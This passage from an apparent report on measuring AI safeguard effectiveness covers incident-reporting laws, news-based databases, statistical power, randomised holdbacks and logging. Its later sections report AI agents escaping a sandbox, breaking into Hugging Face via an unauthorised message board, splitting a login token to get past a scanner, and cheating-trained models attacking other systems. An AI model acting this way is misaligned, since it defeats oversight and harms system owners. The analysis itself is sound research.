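| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 1 January 2026 |
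| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 1 January 2027 |

An amending law moved the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 covers those systems, so it is unlikely to produce many reports before then. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025. New York's date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

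Reporting laws define AI incidents differently. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, California can require a report even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally requires actual harm. New York first drafted a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before it adopted California's definition. A count that combined reports under these laws would depend on where companies operate as well as on what their systems did.

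A reporting duty, like better logging, can raise the number of recorded incidents even while a safeguard reduces harm. The two effects are likely to be confused in the EU, where companies will have to start adding protections to high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents at about the same time. Analysts can reduce the problem by continuing the older news-based series and recording mandatory reports separately.

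Much of the new information may never become public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports, and that the California and New York laws require no public disclosure. Some of the information could still reach news-based databases, for example if companies that must tell a regulator anyway become more willing to tell journalists. The public counts might then rise gradually over a year or two, which is harder to allow for than a jump on a known date.

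### News reports and collision reports

Analysts can seldom check a news-based count against a better record, but self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies testing them there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates cover only 74.)

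The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. News coverage tends to lag behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

They then used fixed rules to sort each month of both series into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

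κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure makes the news-based count look slightly worse than it is. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents and the rules put it in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so its series could never be in that phase, and the two series could not agree in those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still poor.

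The two series also differ in scope. The database includes incidents that happened outside California, involved Teslas with a human driver in charge, or involved a navigation app that gave drivers directions during a wildfire. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from this difference in scope rather than from journalists' choices. But someone using the database to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming safer would have relied on much the same mix of incidents.

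Cruise's suspension of its driverless taxi service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, allows a more specific check. Taking cars off the road prevents them from crashing, so the suspension can serve as a positive control. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none in the mandatory reports, but incidents in the news-based series rose by 0.37 standard deviations, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage.

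The rise of 0.37 standard deviations is only about two more incidents in six months, which could easily be chance. It also covers all companies, while the fall in collisions covers only Cruise. Even so, the news-based series showed no sign of a protective measure that had plainly worked. The suspension worked by removing exposure, so even the collision reports don't show that Cruise's cars became safer per mile.

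Abraham and colleagues compared incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including the suspension, fatal crashes and new regulations. None of the differences was significant. They had expected eight of the events to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after only three of those and rose after four.

Abraham and colleagues call this null result informative, and suggest that companies respond so quickly to a fatal crash that the crash and the response fall into the same window. This happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and Uber suspended testing within nine days. The crash and the suspension appear as separate tests with identical results because they compare the same months. But the database has only about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, or between three and four in a six-month window. Even a fall from four incidents to zero has a p-value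 of 0.125 on an exact test, so these tests could hardly have detected a measure that prevented every incident.

### Did a TikTok policy reduce deepfakes?

Abraham and colleagues did find a significant fall in measured risk in their other case study, which covers 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). After TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, their measure of deepfake risk dropped by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). They write in the main text that "early platform-level governance reduced risk significantly", and conclude that platform-level measures can suppress risk. In the appendix, they warn that the results reflect only associations in time, that other events or trends may overlap with the time windows, and that readers should treat the results as "descriptive evidence".

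The warning in the appendix is right, and even a descriptive reading is generous to this result. Nobody knows how many deepfakes exist, so Abraham and colleagues modelled the number of incidents they would expect each month. They used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend. Their measure of risk is

log(recorded incidents) − log(expected incidents)

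and they compared its average in the three months before the policy with its average in the three months after. At that time, the database contained only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. A three-month window would have less than one incident on average, and about half of such windows would have none.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and Abraham and colleagues don't explain how they treated months without incidents. If they replaced zero with a small number, the measure in those months depends entirely on the expected count. It would fall, for example, when more people bookmarked deepfake software on GitHub, even though the number of incidents was still zero. Several months in a row without incidents would also have very similar values. Because a t-test compares the difference between windows with the variation within them, these values would appear precise and could easily produce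 a very small p-value.

Their other results support this suspicion. When they divided the whole period into segments, they found a low-risk segment from July 2020 to February 2022. Recorded incidents averaged 0.3 a month in that segment, up from 0.2 before it. The drop in measured risk therefore can't reflect fewer recorded incidents, and must come from the expected counts or the treatment of empty months. The segment also begins a month before TikTok's policy.

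After Facebook launched a competition to build deepfake detectors in December 2019, measured risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations. This rise was also significant, so anyone who accepts the TikTok result should accept this one too. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it was probably due to people discovering more deepfakes, and they attribute two other significant rises, after groups of new laws and standards, to an existing upward trend. These explanations are reasonable, but Abraham and colleagues trust the method more when it shows a fall, although it is equally uncertain in both cases. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that no outside intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk.

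TikTok's policy may have reduced deepfakes on TikTok, but this analysis provides essentially no evidence either way. The paper's main argument is that a statistical pipeline applied to incident reports can't determine the state of a risk without expert knowledge. The self-driving comparison supports that argument well, and the TikTok result is a good example of why expert knowledge is needed.

### Reading safety from harm per exposure

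Incident counts are especially misleading when use is growing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If use grew as much as spending, it more than quadrupled, so an unchanged number of incidents would mean that incidents per use fell by over 75%.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then classifying the result:

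| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A case is called unclassifiable when the data are too weak. The label "mitigating" is interpreted as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but it still rests on a before-and-after comparison adjusted only for exposure. If millions of new users ask a chatbot only for recipes, harm per conversation will fall even without any safeguard.

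Their main example avoids that particular problem by counting only conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. Harm means that the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

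Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per unit of exposure fell by about 44%, and the case was classified as mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues derived these numbers from OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use, not from an incident database. To estimate exposure, they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that percentage to estimates of American users of all chatbots. To estimate harm, they multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back a weighted average of those percentages. The calculation assumes that the newer models respond better, so it can't confirm that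 they do.

OpenAI's test also used "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The figure is also doubtful for other companies' chatbots. If those chatbots handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and hadn't improved, the overall share of harmful responses would be 44% instead of 33%, and harm per exposure would have fallen by 27% instead of 44%.

The incident databases gave only a lower bound on the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and an automated count of instances of harm in those incidents rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general reports, one of which was OpenAI's statement about its users.

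OpenAI's test results are some evidence that its safeguards improved, but they come from a direct test of the models and don't show how many people came to less harm as a result. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in their own conclusion as medium, and their simulation gives "mitigating" a probability of only 59%. They label their cases on cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. "Unclassifiable" seems the right answer for most questions about safeguards that rely on public data.

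Insurers might eventually have better data. Trout and colleagues want them to build a shared incident database that includes private information from policyholders. An insurer knows which customers made no claim, so its records also cover cases where nothing went wrong. If it recorded which safeguards each customer used, analysts could compare claims from customers with and without a given safeguard, subject to the usual confounding.

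### How many incidents a comparison needs

Even with perfect exposure data and a constant share of incidents recorded, a record may contain too few incidents to show an effect. The number needed can be estimated by comparing the square roots of counts. If incidents occur independently, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about ½, whether the count is 20 or 2,000. The difference between two square roots then has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 times this standard deviation, or 1.98.

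With n incidents expected before the measure, a rate ratio of RR and equal exposure in both periods, this gives √n − √(n × RR) = 1.98, or

n = (1.98 / (1 − √RR))²

| True reduction | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 25% | 220 | 165 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |

These numbers are minimums. If incidents cluster, so that the variance of the counts is twice their mean, an analyst needs about twice as many.

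The AI Incident Database records 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. At that rate, detecting a halving in incidents would take about six and a half years of data before a protective measure and as many after it, but the whole series covers less than 11 years. At the 2020 rate for deepfakes, the 46 incidents needed before a measure would have taken 13 years or more to accumulate. Since March 2022, the database has recorded about 6.5 deepfake incidents a month, so seven months of data on either side would now be enough. The main obstacles for deepfakes are now changes in exposure and recording, which more incidents can't fix.

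After all corrections, the invented company's ten protected deployments had 30 incidents, compared with 36 expected without the safeguard, a ratio of 0.83. Even if the 36 were exactly right, chance variation in the 30 gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 1.19. The wider interval given earlier, 0.52 to 1.32, also allows for error in the 36. To detect a true reduction of 17%, the company would need about 520 incidents before the safeguard and 430 after it. At 36 incidents per half-year without the safeguard, that would take about seven years before and another seven after. A news-based database that picked up 5% of the company's incidents would contain only one or two of the 30.

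A record with no incidents after a safeguard is introduced only sets an upper limit on the incident rate, though the safeguard's developer may cite it as proof of success. If harmful events occur independently at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n units of exposure is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so zero events are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n.

Suppose an agent caused one incident per 10,000 runs before it got a safeguard and has caused none in the 10,000 runs since. The true rate could still be as high as three per 10,000, because the 95% upper limit after n runs without an incident is about 3/n. Even if the safeguard were useless, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no incidents in those runs. The developer would need 60,000 runs without an incident to conclude that the rate had at least halved. This assumes that every incident would have been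 recorded. If only one in 20 were recorded, the limit would be 60/n, and the developer would need 1.2 million runs without a recorded incident.

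## What developers can learn from their own records

A company that runs an AI system has most of the information that public records leave out. It can count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, look up exactly when a safeguard went live and find the attempts it stopped. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the term near miss for an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are usually much more common than harm, so counting them can shorten a comparison that would otherwise take years. But they are a good substitute for harm only if the safeguard reduces both in roughly the same proportion.

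### When the safeguard also does the counting

Many AI safeguards are classifiers, programs that label requests or actions as harmful and block them. Companies often use the same classifier to count misuse. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests a month and the classifier catches 600. If an update lets it catch 900, recorded misuse rises by half, while the number of harmful requests that get through falls from 400 to 100. If attackers then learn to disguise their requests and the classifier catches only 300, recorded misuse falls by two-thirds, while the number that get through rises to 700.

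Anthropic had an extreme case of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting disabled the classifiers and their logging for its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers' log would have contained no misuse from those eleven months, so misuse would have appeared to begin when the classifiers were turned on.

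Anthropic ran one of its models over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones the model missed, so a company should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones. To compare two periods, it should run the same version of the classifier over both.

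Counts of banned accounts have a similar weakness, because they measure enforcement rather than misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, a success rate of 11%. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3%. The rate may have risen because the company banned more people wrongly, or because more people with good grounds appealed.

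### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. A response counted as undesired if it didn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from live traffic, automated tests and ratings by clinicians:

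| Topic | Reduction in live traffic, against the August model | Reduction in automated tests, against the August model | Reduction in clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The live figures are closest to real use, but OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations there were, or who or what graded them. The share of bad responses also depends on how well OpenAI detects sensitive conversations, since those form the denominator. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages, it would collect ten irrelevant messages for every relevant one. A change in that error rate could alter the share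 of bad responses even if the model stayed the same.

The live figures for self-harm measure the combined effect of several changes, not just the new model. In late September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said the company had begun testing a system that moved sensitive messages to models better suited to them (Willison, 2025). OpenAI introduced the new default model on 3 October. It also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. If OpenAI counted only the default model's responses, moving the hardest messages to other models would also have improved the default model's record.

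Language models graded the automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which favours a new model. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the new model would look nearly perfect. On two self-harm tests OpenAI already had, failures fell by 47% and 44%, less than on any of the tests in the table. Failures also fell by 26% on a test about personal data and by 58% on one about sexual exploitation, so part of the improvement may have come from a general change in the model.

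The clinicians rated over 1,800 responses. They belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, and some of its members had helped write the ideal answers. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings. This disagreement may help explain why they found smaller reductions. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of 49% instead of 75%. The different baseline, GPT-4o, could also account for some of the gap.

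Outsiders can't recalculate these figures, because the live conversations are private and OpenAI uses the tests internally. But all the methods found an improvement, which is good evidence that responses moved closer to OpenAI's guidelines. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and nobody measured whether fewer users came to harm.

### Separating a safeguard from a new model

When a company releases a safeguard together with a new model, it can separate their effects by testing all four combinations on the same tasks. These invented figures are the share of tasks that end in an incident:

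| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| New model | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Incidents fall by 60% after the release, but the safeguard prevents only 20% of incidents with either model. The company has to keep the old model available to measure the safeguard's effect on it.

Changes can also interact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. A safeguard that worked with the old model therefore needs to be tested again with the new one.

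### Safeguards added after incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model designed for very long tasks after it got around its sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. The company then retrained the model and added a monitor that follows each session from start to finish and can pause it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since limited access resumed. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the post doesn't give the number of sessions. The result depends on OpenAI's own staff and systems having noticed any failure, and the post mentions no outside check.

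OpenAI published that statement on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' unauthorised message board to 12 May. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The investigation that uncovered the break-in began only on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. This delay shows that an incident can go unrecognised for weeks, so a period with no known incidents may still include one. The break-in doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about the other model, because these agents were running evaluations with reduced safeguards.

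In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI makes a better comparison. It tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task, with and without the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. The rate "can drop over 100x" when these are included. Changes in conditions over time can't explain the drop, because the comparison doesn't rely on an earlier period. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives the ratio without the counts, and a reduction that large usually takes many thousands of runs to estimate well.

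Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, worked at OpenAI for six days after the break-in. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they investigated how the agents had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. That is a different question from whether OpenAI's product safeguards would have stopped the agents.

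Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says its checks for training tasks that reward cheating helped prevent worse behaviour. To test the checks' importance, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several public models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

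The experiment is good evidence that training on such tasks can cause dangerous behaviour. It probably exaggerates how much the checks prevented, because a model trained without the checks would have seen the ordinary mix of tasks. Anthropic had flagged a little over 10% of that mix, for problems including broken tasks and cheating. Another language model simulated the systems under attack, and an outside review of the real incidents was still only planned.

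### Why a pause says little about a safeguard

Nolan (2026) reports that both companies also paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Like the suspension of Cruise's taxis, a pause removes exposure, so developers can't use a lack of incidents during the pause to judge any safeguard added at the same time.

The weeks after a restart are also hard to interpret. Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk tasks paused. If those tasks had caused 80% of incidents, the total would fall by 80% even if the safeguard did nothing. A fair comparison would count incidents per run, using only tasks that ran both before and after the pause. Even then, regression to the mean would make some improvement likely, because companies tend to pause when incidents have been unusually frequent.

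### Replaying past cases

Before relying on a safeguard, a company can run it on each known past case and calculate the share it flags. OpenAI did this with records from the Hugging Face incident and found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

With the long-running model, OpenAI instead recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and let it act again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also cautioned that the model might not misbehave the same way every time. This is another form of regression to the mean, because the company chose these situations for their bad outcomes. If the model repeats its misbehaviour in only 40% of new runs, a useless safeguard will appear to have prevented it in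 the other 60%. The company can correct for this by running each situation many times with and without the safeguard.

Recorded actions don't vary in this way, but they can't show how a model would respond to being blocked. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. A replay that ended at the first attempt would have counted this case as prevented.

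Known cases may also be easier to detect than unknown ones. Suppose the invented company replays the 60 incidents in its log through a new safeguard, which flags 48 of them, or 80%. Another 60 incidents were never logged, and the safeguard would have flagged only 12 of those. It therefore detects 50% of all incidents. If the agent finds another route in a quarter of the detected cases, the safeguard prevents about 38% of all incidents.

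The result will look even better if the developer tuned the safeguard on the same cases used to test it. OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. Tuning a safeguard on older cases and testing it on newer ones gives a fairer result.

A replay should also include harmless runs. The invented company's agents made 12,000 runs, of which 120 caused incidents. If the safeguard flagged 5% of the harmless runs, it would raise about 600 false alarms and only 60 correct ones. The company would probably then make the safeguard less sensitive, and the replay result would no longer apply to the version in use. OpenAI likewise kept adjusting its safeguards after redeployment to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

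### Users who adapt or go elsewhere

People can change their behaviour once they know about a safeguard. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when its AI rejected or downgraded a request for national security reasons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users who know about a downgrade can rephrase the request or take it to another company. An effect measured while a safeguard is hidden may therefore not last once users know about the safeguard.

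An analyst can look for displacement by following the same users inside and outside the protected space. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) provides data of this kind on 25 moderation actions on Reddit. In the three months before Reddit banned the forum r/ChapoTrapHouse in June 2020, its regular users posted about 866,000 messages there and 1.27 million outside it. In the three months after the ban, they posted 1.28 million messages outside it. They didn't replace the lost messages in the places the dataset covers, but they may have moved to other sites, and the totals don't show whether their messages became more abusive.

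The dataset includes only users who had posted at least ten messages in the forum in the previous three months. People selected for recent activity tend to become less active anyway. After Reddit restricted access to r/ChapoTrapHouse in 2019, messages from these users fell by 31%. But the fall was 37% in the large forum r/AskReddit, where the only intervention was removing individual posts. The 31% fall is therefore not a valid estimate of the restriction's effect.

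An AI developer can follow an account across its own products but not to a competitor's. It can therefore estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents on its own systems, but not how much the safeguard prevents overall.

### Randomising a rollout

In a randomised holdback, a small, randomly chosen group temporarily goes without a new safeguard:

1. The company randomises accounts or organisations instead of sessions. Otherwise, a user blocked in one session could simply open another without the safeguard.
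2. It draws the groups before the launch and keeps all existing safeguards on for everyone.
3. It measures harm in both groups in the same way, with reviewers who don't know which group a case belongs to.
4. It compares the groups as drawn, even if some customers later turn the safeguard on or off.

A smaller holdback exposes fewer people but requires more data. With 10% of accounts held back, the company needs about 2.8 times as many accounts as with an even split. It also needs more data because sessions from the same account resemble one another. With 50 sessions per account and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the company needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many sessions as it would if they were independent.

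If every deployment will eventually get the safeguard, the company can randomise the order in which they get it, a design called a stepped wedge. The invented company could randomly divide its 90 unprotected deployments into three groups of 30, observe them all for two months, and then add the safeguard to one group every two months. In each period, it would compare protected groups with those still waiting, so changes that affected every deployment would cancel out. Without the safeguard, each group would have about 16 incidents in two months. At that rate, the company would have a fair chance of detecting a 50% reduction but little chance of detecting a 17% reduction.

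Some safeguards have to cover everyone at once, so the company can randomise only the timing. Picking the launch date at random prevents the company from choosing to launch right after the worst month. But with 20 possible weeks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20. Turning the safeguard on for ten randomly chosen weeks out of 20 is more informative, because there are 184,756 possible schedules. The p-value is the share of schedules that would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Switching a safeguard on and off works only if its effect stops soon after it is turned off, which rules out measures such as permanent bans.

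Randomisation doesn't stop a company from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. If the company examines 20 independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level even if the safeguard has no effect. Before the launch, the company should write down the main outcome, the exclusions, the method of analysis and the rules for stopping early, and give an outside body a dated copy.

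### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

A holdback exposes people to harm that the company could have prevented. Suppose the invented company withholds from ten average deployments, for six months, a safeguard that prevents a quarter of incidents. Those deployments would normally have 20 incidents in that time, including about five that the safeguard would have prevented. That may be acceptable if the incidents are misdirected invoices, but not if they involve help with biological weapons. For harms that severe, simulations are the better option, even though they may not match real use.

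Defenders of randomisation can reply that companies often introduce safeguards gradually, so a random order needn't delay protection overall. This is convincing if engineering limits cause the delay, but not if a company stretches a two-week rollout to six months to run a study. A random order can also leave the users most at risk waiting. The company could protect them first and randomise the rest, but the estimate would then apply only to the randomised users.

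A company can also compare two versions of a safeguard without withholding it from anyone, much as the search engine Ahmia.fi compared warning messages. This is usually easier to justify, but it shows only which version works better, so finding no difference could mean that both work equally well or that neither works.

The objection is also weaker when nobody knows whether the safeguard works. Safeguards can harm people too, as the 42,000 overturned bans suggest. For moderate harms, a short holdback seems easier to defend than imposing an untested safeguard on everyone indefinitely.

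### What a record needs

Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators need to find the cause of an incident, including software versions, timestamps and logs of changes. An analyst who wants to estimate a safeguard's effect needs much of the same information about uneventful sessions too. At a minimum, the record should contain:

| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
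| Time, with anonymous identifiers for the account, deployment and session | Assign events to periods and recognise repeat attempts |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | Separate the safeguard from other updates |
| Safeguard version and setting, whether it was running and whether users could see it | Identify which sessions had protection, and of what kind |
| Reason for protection, such as a lottery, a customer's choice or past incidents | Judge how the protected and unprotected cases might differ |
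| Number of runs and type of task, including uneventful runs | Calculate rates for comparable tasks |
| Outcome and severity, with attempted, blocked and completed harm kept separate | Distinguish prevention from detection |
| Who or what detected and graded the event, including the classifier's version | Check whether the measurement changed |
| Dates of other changes, such as new reporting rules or pauses | Look for other explanations |

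Companies also have to keep these records long enough. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it had detected a violation. Under that policy, a company re-examining last year's sessions would have the flagged ones but not the ordinary ones. It could keep a random sample of all sessions for longer, with personal details removed, and for the rest keep the fields in the table without the conversation text.

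The same table would help outsiders. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that regulators know much less about AI risks than developers do, partly because companies treat the relevant information as trade secrets. An outside analyst with these fields for every session could recalculate a claimed reduction without reading users' conversations, and would need the text of only a small random sample to check the grading.
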